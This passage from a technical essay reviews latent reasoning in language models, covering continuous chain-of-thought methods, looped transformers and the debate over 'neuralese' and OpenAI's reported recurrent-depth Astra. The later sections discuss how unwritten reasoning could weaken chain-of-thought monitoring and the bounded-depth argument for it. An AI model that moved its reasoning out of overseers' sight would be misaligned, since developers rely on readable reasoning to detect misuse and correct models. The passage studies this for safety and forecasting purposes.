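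To test this more widely, they searched the ten highest-scoring tokens at each position for a complete correct solution, allowing the operands to come from the question. They found one in 65% to 93% of the problems that the models answered correctly, depending on the model and method, and in 24% to 36% of those the models got wrong. Solutions taken from unrelated problems appeared in only 2% to 8% of cases, so the method doesn't find a solution in every set of numbers.

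They also developed a way to recover a solution without knowing it in advance. They guessed which calculation a latent vector held, changed a number in the question and checked whether the vector's top number changed as expected. For GPT-2 with Coconut, this recovered a complete solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three such checks, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three. The rate fell by up to 49 percentage points for Coconut with the larger Llama model.

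Researchers replaced individual latent vectors in a CODI model to find out whether the model uses these numbers. In one problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 members, and then each member recruits 2 more. The solution is 3 + 5 = 8, then 8 × 2 = 16, then 8 + 16 = 24. The third of the model's six latent vectors held the 8, and the fifth held the 16.

Replacing either vector with an average from other problems with the same intermediate value left accuracy unchanged, while an average from problems with a different value reduced it. Changing the value in the fifth vector changed the answer to match in only a minority of cases, but far more often than inserting a random vector did. When the numbers in the question were blurred so that the model could hardly ever answer from the question alone, restoring the original latent vectors brought accuracy back to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. Averaged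 vectors that shared only the intermediate values restored accuracy just as well.

So this model did calculate in its latent steps, and it used them much as it would have used written tokens, storing one intermediate number in each of two vectors. It did no worse with the averaged vectors, which kept almost nothing specific to the problem except that number. The model therefore got little from any extra information a latent vector can hold.

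Training may explain this, since both Coconut and CODI learn from written solutions. A model that learned latent reasoning from scratch might store more information in its vectors, in ways that are harder to recognise. But no such model has shown this advantage in these experiments, and training Coconut without written steps failed.

### Later methods

CODI replaces Coconut's gradual stages with imitation. A single model learns to solve each problem both in writing and with latent steps. Training moves its internal vectors just before the answer in the latent solution closer to those at the same point in the written solution. CODI also passes each final vector through a small extra network before feeding it back. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's main tests on GSM8k, CODI scored 42.2% with GPT-2, slightly above the 41.6% for written reasoning. With Llama 3.2 1B, it scored 56.0%, compared with 59.4%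 for written reasoning and 35.7% for Coconut.

Both methods have trouble with longer chains. According to *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026), training becomes unstable as the number of latent steps grows, and the vectors become so similar that they lose their separate meanings. SIM-CoT adds a second network during training, which is trained to reconstruct each written step from the corresponding latent vector. This keeps the vectors distinct, but it ties latent reasoning even more closely to the written solution.

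Other methods feed back a mixture of token vectors. In Soft Thinking, which *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) uses as a point of comparison, the next input is

$x_{t+1}^1 = \sum_v p_v E[v]$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. A model that is split 60–40 between "cup 2" and "cup 3" therefore passes both to layer 1 in those proportions. The mixture still discards anything in the final vector that doesn't affect the next-token probabilities. Its advantage is that the input is made of vectors the model already knows how to read.

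Yerram, He and Choi (2026), in *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models*, propose a related method called C-MTP. It predicts several tokens of the written chain at once, averages their vectors and uses the average as the next input:

$z_i = \dfrac{1}{s} \sum_{j=1}^{s} E[c_{(i-1)s+j}]$

Here $c$ is the written chain and $s$ is the number of tokens in each group. During training, the software can compute every average from the known text, so it can train all the steps in parallel. This avoids the main drawback of Coconut, which has to run $n + 1$ passes in sequence to train a chain of $n$ latent steps. However, the late layers can send back only the tokens they predict, and the average doesn't record the order of those tokens.

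Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to latent steps than to words. It usually runs several attempts at a problem and makes the choices in the successful ones more likely. In a written chain those choices are the words, but a Coconut chain is the same on every attempt, and its vectors have no probabilities to adjust. Adding randomness can help, as in CoLaR, which predicts a probability distribution over the next vector and samples from it.

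*Beyond the Eye* (2026) describes work on continuous chains of thought, mostly in models that reason about images. Two of these are EVA, which trains its written output and latent states separately, and Monet, which has its own training rule for continuous latent steps. Neither shows whether reinforcement learning can produce long chains of latent reasoning about maths or code, the areas where it has helped written chains most.

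### Comparisons on equal terms

A fair comparison would give latent and written reasoning the same base model, training data and amount of computation. None of these experiments does all of that. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's three-mode models use the same weights and training data for both kinds of reasoning, but the written chains are several times longer than the latent ones.

Hao and colleagues came closer to comparing written and latent reasoning with equal computation when answering. They trained GPT-2 models to skip the first one, two, three or all of the written steps in GSM8k problems, and measured accuracy against the number of tokens generated. Accuracy fell quickly as the models skipped more steps, but much less when two latent steps replaced each skipped step. Latent steps therefore gave better accuracy when only a few forward passes were available, but written reasoning was still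 more accurate at full length.

These written chains are also unusually short. The training set used for most GSM8k results contains bare equations with about 25 tokens per problem, whereas current reasoning models can write thousands. Yerram and colleagues compared the methods on both the equations and longer chains. On the equations, with Llama 3.2 1B, written reasoning scored 61.9%, SIM-CoT 54.0% and CODI 53.0%. CODI and C-MTP remained competitive when the solutions were written in full sentences, at about 62 tokens per solution.

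On harder problems from the MATH benchmark, with language-model-written chains averaging about 350 tokens, both CODI and C-MTP fell to about 35% of the accuracy of written reasoning. Compressing a long chain into too few vectors doesn't seem to explain both drops, because CODI has a fixed number of latent steps but C-MTP uses more steps for a longer chain. One likely cause of C-MTP's drop is that it trains on correct averages but has to build on its own predictions when it answers, so its mistakes accumulate.

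## Looped transformers

A looped transformer runs each token through the same layers several times before it outputs anything, so it gains depth without the extra positions that a continuous chain of thought adds. Developers can build the loop into ordinary pretraining on text, so the model doesn't need written solutions to imitate.

### How Huginn works

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained the looped model Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters, on 800 billion tokens. It stores only eight layers. Two input layers turn the text $x$ into vectors $e$, a block of four layers runs $r$ times, and two output layers make the prediction $p$:

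$e = P(x), \qquad s_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}), \qquad p = C(s_r)$

At the start of each loop, the block joins $e$ to the current state $s_{i-1}$ and uses a learned matrix to shrink the result back to the normal width. Because the block receives the input on every loop, it doesn't have to preserve the question in the state it is rewriting. The state starts as random noise, which encourages the model to settle on the same result from any starting state. With 32 loops, a token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

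Each training sequence gets a random number of loops, usually below the average but occasionally far above it. The model has to make usable predictions after any number of loops, so a user can choose the number later. To save memory, truncated backpropagation computes updates to the repeated block from only the last eight loops. A 32-loop run therefore never directly trains loop 3 to produce something that loop 30 uses.

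### What attention can read in a looped model

Each layer computes new keys and values in every loop. For the purposes of attention, Huginn at 32 loops is a 132-layer transformer with repeated weights, so the usual access rule applies. In loop 5, a new token can read what loops 1 to 4 computed at earlier tokens, but nothing from loop 6 onwards. Looping therefore adds depth per token but no new way for information to pass between tokens.

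Reusing the same weights can still help. Each loop sends results from the later layers back through the earlier ones, as Biran and colleagues did by hand with back-patching. A looped model also needs only one copy of a skill that a plain transformer might have to learn at several depths, which addresses part of Lunt's complaint about duplication.

The memory needed for the extra keys and values grows in proportion to the number of loops (*LoopCoder-v2*, 2026). Some models can share cache slots between loops. Geiping and colleagues gave Huginn 16 slots, so that loop 17 overwrote loop 1, and saw no loss on maths problems or in conversation. Sharing also lets early loops use results from late loops, as described earlier.

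Sharing a cache between loops does not always work so well. *Closing the Loop* (Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues, 2026) found that reusing only the last loop's cache made its larger model worse at long written reasoning, although the developers of Ouro, another looped model, had reported almost no loss. Keeping the first loop's cache separate and sharing one among the other three halved the cache memory, but accuracy on 300 maths problems fell by 3.7 points, which could be chance. These models had not trained with shared caches, so the tests show how much accuracy they lose when the extra route is added, not how much they could gain from it.

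### Gains over a model of the same size

The effect of looping is clearest on small artificial tasks. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) compared a single layer, the same layer looped, and an ordinary model as deep as the looped one. The tasks were adding up three-digit numbers, solving maths problems written as linked equations, and p-hop, which requires repeatedly finding an earlier occurrence of a letter and moving to the letter after it.

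| Task | One layer, used once | One layer, looped | Ordinary model of equal depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 32 numbers | 0.0% | 99.6% (12 loops) | 100% (12 layers) |
| Make 32 hops through the letters | 49.0% | 99.5% (6 loops) | 99.6% (6 layers) |
| Solve the linked equations | 24.5% | 73.2% (8 loops) | 73.2% (8 layers) |

Performance on these tasks depended on depth, and adding weights made little difference. The tasks suit looping unusually well because each repeats one operation many times. A language model, however, also has to store facts about the world in its weights.

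The same team then trained language models of up to a billion parameters on 250 billion tokens of text. A 24-layer model predicted text better than looped models that reached the same depth by repeating a smaller set of layers. On reasoning tests, however, the looped models came much closer to it and sometimes beat it. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of depth, so each doubling of the number of loops added about the same number of points.

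In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied looping at a much larger scale, training their Ouro models on 7.7 trillion tokens. They report that Ouro models of 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, with four loops, match ordinary models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks. In controlled tests, looped and ordinary models both stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, but the looped ones were much better at combining facts, which agrees with the small-scale results. The benchmark comparison is weaker evidence because the larger models were trained on different data.

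Huginn has a better control, an ordinary model with the same number of parameters and the same training data. After 180 billion tokens of training, the ordinary model scored 2.2% on GSM8k maths problems and Huginn scored 10.2% with 32 loops. Geiping and colleagues conclude that recurrence helps most on harder tasks, but their other scores don't show this consistently. Huginn led by 2.2 points on the harder set of ARC science questions, but by 7.4 points on SciQ, which they describe as straightforward recall.

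### Gains at equal compute

A model that loops four times does about four times as much computation per token as an unlooped model of the same size, so it is not surprising when it performs better. The developer could have spent that computation on a larger model or more data instead. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) accept in *Loop the Loopies!* that multiplying the parameters by $N$ usually beats looping $N$ times.

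Huginn's published scores can be roughly compared with those of OLMo 2 32B. Geiping and colleagues estimate that training Huginn took about as much computation as training a 32-billion-parameter transformer, and they also tested OLMo 2 32B when it had been trained on the same number of tokens as Huginn.

| Test | Huginn, 32 loops | OLMo 2 32B after 800 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 31.4% | 59.5% |
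| HellaSwag (common sense) | 65.2% | 79.9% |
| GSM8k, with a written chain | 34.6% | 32.4% |
| MATH | 12.6% | 5.7% |

Huginn has about a ninth of the other model's parameters. It scores far lower on knowledge but higher on these two maths tests, by margins ranging from slight to clear. The two models were trained on different mixtures of text, which may explain some of the difference.

Marchenko and colleagues avoided that problem by training a looped model, LoopLM, and two ordinary models on the same 310 billion tokens. LoopLM stores 24 layers and 1.4 billion parameters. One ordinary model is the same size. The other has 72 layers and 3.9 billion parameters, so it matches LoopLM's depth and inference compute at three loops.

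| Test | Ordinary, 1.4B | LoopLM, 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops | Ordinary, 3.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | 69.1 | 60.7 | 76.5 | 81.6 | 83.3 | 82.8 |
| MATH | 54.1 | 44.2 | 60.9 | 63.6 | 63.8 | 64.5 |
| DROP (reading) | 38.6 | 22.2 | 45.0 | 57.4 | 60.6 | 58.6 |
| MMLU | 46.5 | 40.8 | 52.6 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 58.2 |
| HellaSwag | 57.3 | 51.0 | 56.9 | 58.9 | 59.3 | 67.9 |

At three loops, LoopLM nearly equals the larger model on maths and reading, with 37% of its parameters. The larger model keeps a clear lead on tests such as HellaSwag, possibly because its additional weights hold more facts. LoopLM took 1.4 times as much computation to train, because it ran all four loops throughout training. Looping therefore saved memory for weights but not computation. Each model was trained only once, so small differences may not be reliable. In a later comparison at 419 billion tokens,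 the looped model again fell between the two ordinary ones, and was further behind the larger one on maths.

*Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) compared using extra computation for more loops with using it for more training text, while keeping the number of parameters fixed. At small computing budgets, its 140-million-parameter model did slightly better without loops. At the largest budget, the model scored 16.2 on Core, a combined benchmark score, with ten loops, and 15.0 when all the extra computation went into data. According to the paper's fit, a model trained with ten times the computation should use about 2.5 times as many loops and 6 times as much text. (These multiply to more than ten because the model loops only its middle third.) This is good evidence for looping when a model has to fit on a small device, but the comparison does not include using a larger model instead.

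Gao and colleagues also claim that their Loopie model outperformed a larger ordinary model. Loopie has 20 billion parameters and uses 2 billion for each token, while the ordinary model has 30 billion and uses 3 billion. The ordinary model led early on, but Loopie overtook it after roughly 600 billion of the 800 billion training tokens.

The two models took equal time to train, not equal computation. Loopie stores 27 layers instead of 48, which leaves room in memory to process more text at once and keeps the hardware busier. The team spent this saving on wider layers. With two loops and vectors of 2,304 numbers instead of 2,048, Loopie's main computation per token is

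$\dfrac{27 \times 2 \times 2304^2}{48 \times 2048^2} \approx 1.42$

times that of the ordinary model. This is a fair comparison for a developer who pays for machine time, but some of Loopie's lead may come from the additional computation.

Loopie is also poor evidence that models gain from sending late results back to early layers. It runs layer 1 twice, then layer 2 twice, and so on, so layer 27's output never goes back to layer 1. In a smaller version, this order overtook looping through the whole stack after about 1.2 trillion training tokens. Counting repeats, Loopie has a depth of 54 layers, barely more than the 48 of the model it is compared with. The eight benchmarks in these comparisons test knowledge, reading and common sense, so a benefit for long calculations might not show up.

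### Why developers use so few loops

Even Huginn, at 132 layers, is probably not much deeper than the largest ordinary transformers, and Ouro reaches only 96 by looping four times through a 24-layer block. Developers have stayed at these depths partly because training becomes unstable at greater depths. According to Marchenko and colleagues, Ouro began with eight loops, but the team cut the number to four after sudden jumps in the model's error. Huginn's first large run stalled when its hidden states became the same for every token.

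Prairie and colleagues explain one cause of instability by writing each loop as

$h_{t+1} = A h_t + B e + R(h_t, e)$

where $h_t$ is the state after $t$ loops, $A$ determines how much of the state carries over, $B$ adds the input, and $R$ contains the attention and feed-forward blocks. If $A$ multiplies part of the state by 1.2 each time, that part grows about 340-fold in 32 loops. In their tests, the runs that failed had learned a matrix $A$ whose largest factor was 1 or more. Parcae restricts every factor to between 0 and 1. It trained successfully at all five learning rates they tried, while the unmodified design managed only the lowest.

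Stability doesn't make additional loops useful. Huginn's score on HellaSwag rises from 43.5% at 4 loops to 58.5% at 8 and 64.7% at 16, but only to 65.2% at 32. When Marchenko and colleagues trained a model with eight loops, the last four each changed its prediction error by about 0.01 or less. For Parcae, the error after $T$ loops follows

$\mathcal{L}(T) = \mathcal{L}_\infty + Z e^{-zT/\mu}$

where $\mu$ is the average number of loops in training and the other symbols are fitted constants. The gains level off near $\mu$, so a user can't make the model think much harder just by running it longer than it ran in training.

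A developer could also reserve the later loops for difficult tokens. Ouro has an exit gate, which estimates a probability $\lambda_t$ of stopping after each loop. The chance of stopping at loop $t$ is

$p_t = \lambda_t \prod_{j<t} (1 - \lambda_j)$

and the model stops once the total passes a chosen threshold. If the gate gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 after the first three loops, the running total is 0.10, 0.37 and then 0.69, so a threshold of 0.5 stops the model at loop 3.

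In some of Marchenko and colleagues' runs, the gate learned to stop after the first loop almost every time. Later loops then received almost no training, and the model became an ordinary transformer, even though its prediction error looked normal. Raising the learning rate gradually at the start and penalising uneven use of the loops prevented the problem.

Reinforcement learning has not clearly helped loops the way it helped written chains. According to Marchenko and colleagues, Ouro's developers reported no gain from it on their final model. A method that assigns credit to individual loops raised the GSM8k score of an early version of LoopLM by 12 points, but did not raise the MATH score of a stronger model from an earlier run. Loops share the disadvantage described earlier for Coconut's latent steps.

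### Loops compared with written steps

A loop and a written token both let a model run its layers again. Saunshi and colleagues prove that $T$ loops can reproduce $T$ steps of a written chain. Xu and Sato (2025), in *To CoT or To Loop?*, treat a computation as a network of small operations and show when loops can do more. A written chain can carry out the computation in about as many steps as there are operations (the network's size), whereas a looped model needs only about as many loops as there are operations on the network's longest path (its depth).

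Suppose 1,024 people enter a knockout tournament of rock, paper, scissors, and each always plays the same move. The tournament has 1,023 matches in ten rounds. A model could find the winning move by writing down the result of every match, which takes 1,023 tokens. A looped model can compute all the matches in a round at once, so it needs ten loops. In practice, the written chain could be shorter, because one pass through many layers can cover several rounds.

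In their later paper, Xu and Sato prove a gap between looped transformers and any written chain of limited length. TC$^k$ is the class of problems that polynomial-size threshold circuits can solve with depth proportional to $(\log n)^k$, where $n$ is the input length. A looped transformer whose number of loops is proportional to $(\log n)^k$ can solve exactly the problems in TC$^k$, while a model that writes that many tokens and picks them deterministically can solve only problems in TC$^{k-1}$.

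For 1,024 inputs and $k = 2$, this means roughly 100 loops or 100 tokens. The proof divides the 100 tokens into ten blocks of ten. By the earlier counting argument, a block this short adds only a constant depth, so the whole chain adds a depth of about ten, compared with 100 for the looped model. The result depends on the unproven but widely held belief that TC$^k$ contains problems that TC$^{k-1}$ does not.

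The proofs also assume the looped model has generous resources. Its vectors can grow with the input, its weights can differ for each input length, and it can use blank positions as extra space. In the construction for general networks, the number of parameters grows with the size of the computation, whereas a written chain works with a much smaller model. The 2025 version also lets every position attend to later ones, which ordinary language models cannot do.

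Counting a loop and a token as one step each also favors the looped model. In the tournament, ten loops over 1,024 positions take 10,240 position updates, while reading the players once and writing 1,023 results takes about 2,050. Xu and Sato defend the comparison on speed, because writing one token at a time leaves much of a modern processor idle. That is reasonable if the aim is a quick answer, but less so if the aim is to use less compute.

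Loops lose this advantage when the work is one long chain of steps. A calculation of 1,000 steps with no shortcut has a depth of 1,000, so a looped model would need about as many loops as a written chain needs tokens. Current looped models use two to a few dozen loops, while written chains can run to thousands of tokens, so only written chains are now long enough for such problems.

Written chains can also sample at random, which helps with the approximate counting described earlier. Take three seats in a row, and suppose no two neighbours may both be occupied. To estimate the number of permitted arrangements, a model samples some and finds that about 3/5 leave the first seat empty. Of those, 2/3 leave the second empty, and of those, 1/2 leave the third empty. The one arrangement with every seat empty therefore makes up

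$\dfrac{3}{5} \times \dfrac{2}{3} \times \dfrac{1}{2} = \dfrac{1}{5}$

of the total, so there are five arrangements.

This method requires a problem where fixing one choice leaves a smaller problem of the same kind, and where sampling is feasible. Xu and Sato (2025) add that running even a fairly unreliable written chain of thought many times and combining the answers can succeed.

A model can both loop and write out its reasoning, and the strongest looped models do. OrbitLM, the larger model from Marchenko and colleagues, loops four times for every token of its written reasoning. It solved 66.5% of the problems in the 2025 AIME competition in at least one of ten attempts, about the same as the small Ouro model that also writes out its reasoning. Neither result shows how much of the written reasoning the loops could replace.

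Marchenko and colleagues converted Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary transformer, into a looped model and trained it on problems with final answers but no written reasoning. Repeating its layers made the predictions slightly worse until they mixed the original input back in at each loop. With two loops, the model scored 71.0% on GSM8k, compared with 66.6% for the unlooped model after the same training. Qwen3-4B, which takes somewhat more compute to run than the looped model, scored 82.9%. A second loop can therefore improve accuracy without written reasoning to copy, but in this test it helped much less than using a larger model.

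### Reading the intermediate loops

Some looped models are easier to inspect than a continuous chain of thought because they can make a prediction after every loop. Ouro's training scores the prediction from each loop, so anyone with the weights can see which word the model would choose after one, two or three loops.

Looped transformers can predict most tokens with few loops. Marchenko and colleagues used one loop of LoopLM to draft four tokens at a time and all four loops to check them. The four-loop model accepted an average of 3.1 of the four tokens. But LoopLM's accuracy on GSM8k rises from 61% with one loop to 83% with four, so the later loops matter for a minority of tokens that can decide the answer.

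Geiping and colleagues stopped Huginn whenever another loop barely changed its predicted probabilities. Huginn averaged 3.5 more loops on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school maths. The number of loops is therefore not a simple measure of how many reasoning steps a question needs, and may partly reflect how many next words are plausible.

Geiping and colleagues also plotted how Huginn's internal state moved from loop to loop. The state settled at a fixed point for many tokens. It circled at the "3" in a maths problem about a three-egg omelette, and drifted steadily in one direction at the word "wrong" in another question. They suggest that circling may help with arithmetic and that the model could use drifting to count the loops. They did not test either explanation by altering these patterns to see whether the answers changed.

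Zhu and colleagues argue that Ouro's reasoning is more faithful than written chains because its intermediate results match its final answers more closely. This agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness, since a model that settled on an answer in the first loop for a bad reason would also produce matching results in every later loop. A prediction after each loop shows the model's current answer, but a written chain can also show the steps that led to it.

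## How large a step latent reasoning would be

Researchers have tested latent reasoning mostly in small models, where it has not yet beaten long written chains of thought on hard problems, so predictions about larger models depend on arguments about how such models work. Different people emphasize bandwidth, depth, or training cost, which affects whether anyone would build such a model. Since September 2026 there has also been a possible real example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

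### The case for a large gain

*AI 2027* predicts the largest gain from latent reasoning. Neuralese arrives in March 2027 in its scenario, as Lunt notes. Its technical argument relies on both depth and bandwidth.

A written token and a latent vector both let a model continue computing after its last layer, because both are fed back to the first layer. Replacing written tokens with latent steps therefore adds no depth overall, and it removes text that a person could read to follow the reasoning. If neuralese is to be a large leap beyond today's reasoning models, most of the gain has to come from passing more information from each forward pass to the next.

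A vector can hold far more information than a token, but the bandwidth argument also depends on models making good use of the extra room, and there is little evidence that they do. The best support is a proof that one vector can hold many branches of a search at once, which a two-layer model trained from scratch learned to do. But the CODI model did no worse when its latent vectors kept little more than one intermediate number each. Some models also did about equally well on competition maths whether they carried forward 7,000 tokens of earlier text or only 1,000.

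Arike gives both sides of this argument in *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*. He paraphrases the researcher Eric Drexler, who argues that it would be strange if the best language for machines that can use rich vectors consisted of tokens for "mouth noises". The opposing argument is that the vocabulary may already divide the space of possible thoughts along the lines that matter, so that most of the lost detail is superfluous. A narrow input may also help the early layers specialise in reading text, because they don't have to sort through everything left over from the previous pass.

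Drexler's point is weaker than it seems. A model looks up each token as a vector whose meaning it learned in training, so it never handles the noises. Attention also passes on the model's internal vectors along with the token.

### Lunt's case for a plateau

Lunt also believes the lack of recurrence is a serious handicap, but he concludes that language models will stall. He distinguishes shallow thinking, which is recall and step-by-step processing, including even complicated arithmetic, from deep thinking, in which the unconscious mind explores many paths at once and finds a new connection. He thinks language models keep improving at shallow thinking but have barely improved at deep thinking.

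His argument from depth is that GPT-3 has 96 layers, so within one token it cannot solve a problem that takes more than 96 steps. His example comes from the Collatz conjecture, in which you repeatedly halve a number if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps to reach 1. The premise is roughly right for a single pass, although one layer can sometimes do several steps and a model may have memorised the answer. It does not hold for a model that reasons in writing, which can write 82, 41, 124 and so on, and needs only enough layers to do one step at a time.

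Lunt calls the chain of thought a hack and says it loses the model's implicit judgements about which paths looked promising, along with any abstractions it had formed on the way. This is an argument about bandwidth, and the loss is only partial, because attention keeps such judgements available to the higher layers.

He also argues that a very wide network can learn the same idea several times, with the copies never connecting. For example, it might learn that correlation is not causation once for psychology research and again for software testing. Looping partly remedies this, and the Ouro results support him a little, since the looped models combined facts better than ordinary ones.

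Lunt's forecast runs to the end of 2027, and he admits that it comes from intuition from working with these models. So far the evidence is against a plateau. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, writes that Astra outperforms its predecessor in practically every category. But if Astra uses loops, its progress is a poor test of what models without recurrence can do.

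Lunt also predicts that models will still reason in text rather than neuralese at the end of 2027, because recurrent models are hard to train and expensive to run. The claim about training is well supported for recurrence from token to token, but much less so for loops, which still allow training to run in parallel across tokens.

### Doubts about bandwidth

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn questions whether more bandwidth leads to better reasoning, since higher bandwidth does not help every system and other factors could outweigh the benefit where it does. In the online exchange about neuralese mentioned earlier, 1a3orn asked whether anyone had made a careful case that neuralese is better or inevitable, and found the article that others recommended unsatisfying. That article treated strange wording in chains of thought as a sign that models are compressing their thoughts. 1a3orn replied that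 flawed training could produce the same strangeness without making the model more efficient.

Others in the exchange found the doubt hard to understand, because a hidden state can hold much more information than a token. One suggested that 1a3orn was not denying this, only questioning whether more bits lead to better reasoning. If so, the doubt is well founded, since no experiment has shown a model's reasoning improving in proportion to the size of the vector it passes back.

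The doubt about bandwidth does not refute the argument that late results should be able to reach early layers. A model that could pass back only a few hundred useful bits might still benefit if those bits saved it from writing twenty tokens. It would reason faster, as Coconut showed on school maths problems, but it is less clear that it could solve more problems.

One participant thought that neuralese would almost certainly work better if computing power were unlimited, but was unsure whether it would in practice. They suggested that developers might divide a model into a large part for memorised facts and a small part for reasoning. Only the small part would need neuralese, which would limit the extra computation needed for training. Nobody in the exchange cited a working example.

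### Thirteen arguments and no verdict

Arike collected six arguments for a transition to neuralese and seven against, and did not reach a confident opinion. Several of these arguments concern bandwidth, the parallelism of training, and how long deep models take to train. The others depend less on those mechanisms and vary in strength.

One argument for neuralese is that a model able to reason in both words and vectors is strictly more powerful in the limit, because it can do everything a written chain can do and can switch to vectors whenever they are more efficient. This is true by construction, but it ignores the difficulty of learning to reason in vectors, so it is little help in predicting when a developer would adopt neuralese. Another argument is that a model should learn a good reasoning procedure in its weights more easily than it learns which words to write as steps. That is plausible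 if one pass has enough layers for the whole procedure. For longer problems, the model needs to continue reasoning past the last layer, in either vectors or words.

Analogies with people support both sides. Einstein said that words seemed to play no part in his thinking, and some people report having no inner voice at all. A 2015 study found no correlation between impaired inner speech and the mental skills used for planning and attention, but it had only 11 patients and measured inner speech with a silent rhyming test. But most people think partly in words and find it useful to write things down. Arike treats all this as weak evidence, which seems right because a human brain has internal feedback whether or not it uses words.

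He also argues that researchers have known for about 30 years that recurrence makes training unstable, and would probably have found an easy solution if one existed. When he wrote in 2025, no neuralese model worked at scale. Developers have since trained looped models on trillions of tokens, so his argument is now weaker for looped models. It still applies to long chains of vectors that run from token to token.

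Readable reasoning has commercial value too. Customers use it to find out why a model ignored an instruction, and developers use it to detect misuse. A commenter on Arike's post added that readable reasoning may help models improve. A model could reread a written chain of thought, find a mistake, insert a correction and continue from there. If the revised chain led to a better answer, the developer could train on it. Arike accepted the point but thought neuralese models might eventually learn to reflect on their own vectors.

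At the time, a prediction market set up by the safety researcher Fabien Roger gave a 47% chance that the first transformative AI systems would reason mainly in text. Arike thought the chance was slightly higher.

### What OpenAI has confirmed about Astra

On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, another name for a looped transformer. According to Hashim, the claim came from one anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. Arike (2026) adds in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* that The Information compared the method to Huginn's and said OpenAI was limiting its use to keep the chain of thought legible. If these reports are accurate, Astra has recurrence in depth only.

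Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded within hours. He blamed "confused reporting" and said that the depth of the computation graph of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him to the same statement. On 9 September, after Astra's release, Raschka still described the details of its architecture as rumours.

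| Detail of Astra's design | How well established |
|---|---|
| Depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's | OpenAI's chief scientist stated it, without giving figures |
| Use of recurrent depth | One anonymous source; the chief scientist did not deny it |
| Three or four loops | An outsider's guess |
| 180 layers, compared with 120 in GPT-4 | Invented figures that illustrate the argument |
| Loops that share one cache | Speculation, with no direct evidence |

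The guess of three or four loops is Arike's. He assumes that Astra's stack of layers is somewhat shallower than GPT-4's, but by no more than half. If GPT-4 has depth $D$ and Astra runs a stack of depth $b$ a total of $k$ times, Pachocki's statement requires

$k\,b \le 2D$

With $b$ between $D/2$ and $D$, the maximum number of loops is between two and four, so Arike's guess is at the upper end of what his assumption allows.

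The guess also assumes that the whole stack repeats, but Huginn and Parcae repeat only their middle layers. If GPT-4 had 120 layers, the limit would be 240. A model with 60 stored layers that repeated only 20 of them could then run those 20 layers ten times (40 + 20 × 10 = 240). So outsiders can infer very little about the number of loops from the depth limit.

Pachocki did not say whether "depth of the computation graph" meant layers or individual operations, or whether he was counting one token or a whole answer. The second distinction makes almost no difference to unwritten depth in an ordinary transformer, but it could make a very large difference in a model whose loops share a cache, because unwritten depth could grow with every token there.

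MBaert, who raised that possibility, tested it informally in an update to *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability*. MBaert gave models long chains of simple arithmetic and asked for only the final result, with no written reasoning. At first, Astra handled chains about four times as long as the next best OpenAI model could, and seven times as long as GPT-4 could. MBaert then found that Astra could sometimes predict the result using statistical tricks, and switched to operations that make guessing harder. Astra's lead over all the other models fell to about threefold.

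This result is striking, but it does not show what the architecture is, and MBaert accepts that the gap alone proves nothing. In theory, a model with modestly more depth can handle much longer chains, because it can combine steps in pairs. Better training might also teach a model to use the same layers more effectively.

### The reactions

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote before OpenAI responded that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, responded with expletives. The report they were reacting to did not give the number of loops, and a model with hundreds of loops would be very different from one with two.

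After Pachocki's statement, Greenblatt welcomed the information and narrowed his concern. He wrote that Astra might have a dial that OpenAI has set to a low depth but could easily turn up. He asked whether OpenAI could run the model at a much greater depth with little or no further training, whether Astra was already unusually good at unwritten reasoning, and whether the design made it natural to increase depth in future models. He would be much less concerned if extra loops would add little.

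Published experiments partly answer whether running a model with more loops would help. In Parcae, the gains levelled off near the average number of loops used in training, so adding loops to a model trained at three would probably achieve little. Adding them to a model that trained with many loops but runs with few could achieve more, and OpenAI has not ruled out such a setup. Reassuringly, the larger published models have used fewer loops. Huginn averaged 32 in training, Ouro used four and Loopie two. But all of them are far smaller than Astra, so the best number at its scale could be different.

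Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*, argued that the word "recurrence" may alarm people more than it should. Running one block of layers three times puts as much sequential computation between one written token and the next as running three separate blocks. OpenAI could have added ordinary layers instead, as developers had done for years without anyone objecting. Arike agrees that a looped model is no more worrying than an ordinary model with the same maximum depth, but he is still more concerned about looped models in general. Adding ordinary layers slows every stage of training, and the depth remains fixed afterwards, whereas a developer could train a looped model with a few loops, using less compute, and then try to run it with many.

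### What a doubling of depth might be worth

Estimates of how much Astra could gain from looping vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Alexander asked Fable, one of Anthropic's models, to compare the options in units of one model generation, such as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Its estimates were 0.03 generations for doubling the number of layers by looping and about 0.25 for doubling the number of real layers. These are an AI's guesses, not measurements, but their ranking is consistent with the experiments in which larger models beat looped ones.

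A commentator quoted by Arike gave a higher figure. In one study, running the same block twice helped about as much as having 1.38 times as many parameters. At that rate, a looped model with 7.25 trillion parameters would perform like an ordinary one with 10 trillion. The memory saved would be valuable to a company that serves hundreds of millions of users, but the model would not gain a new kind of ability.

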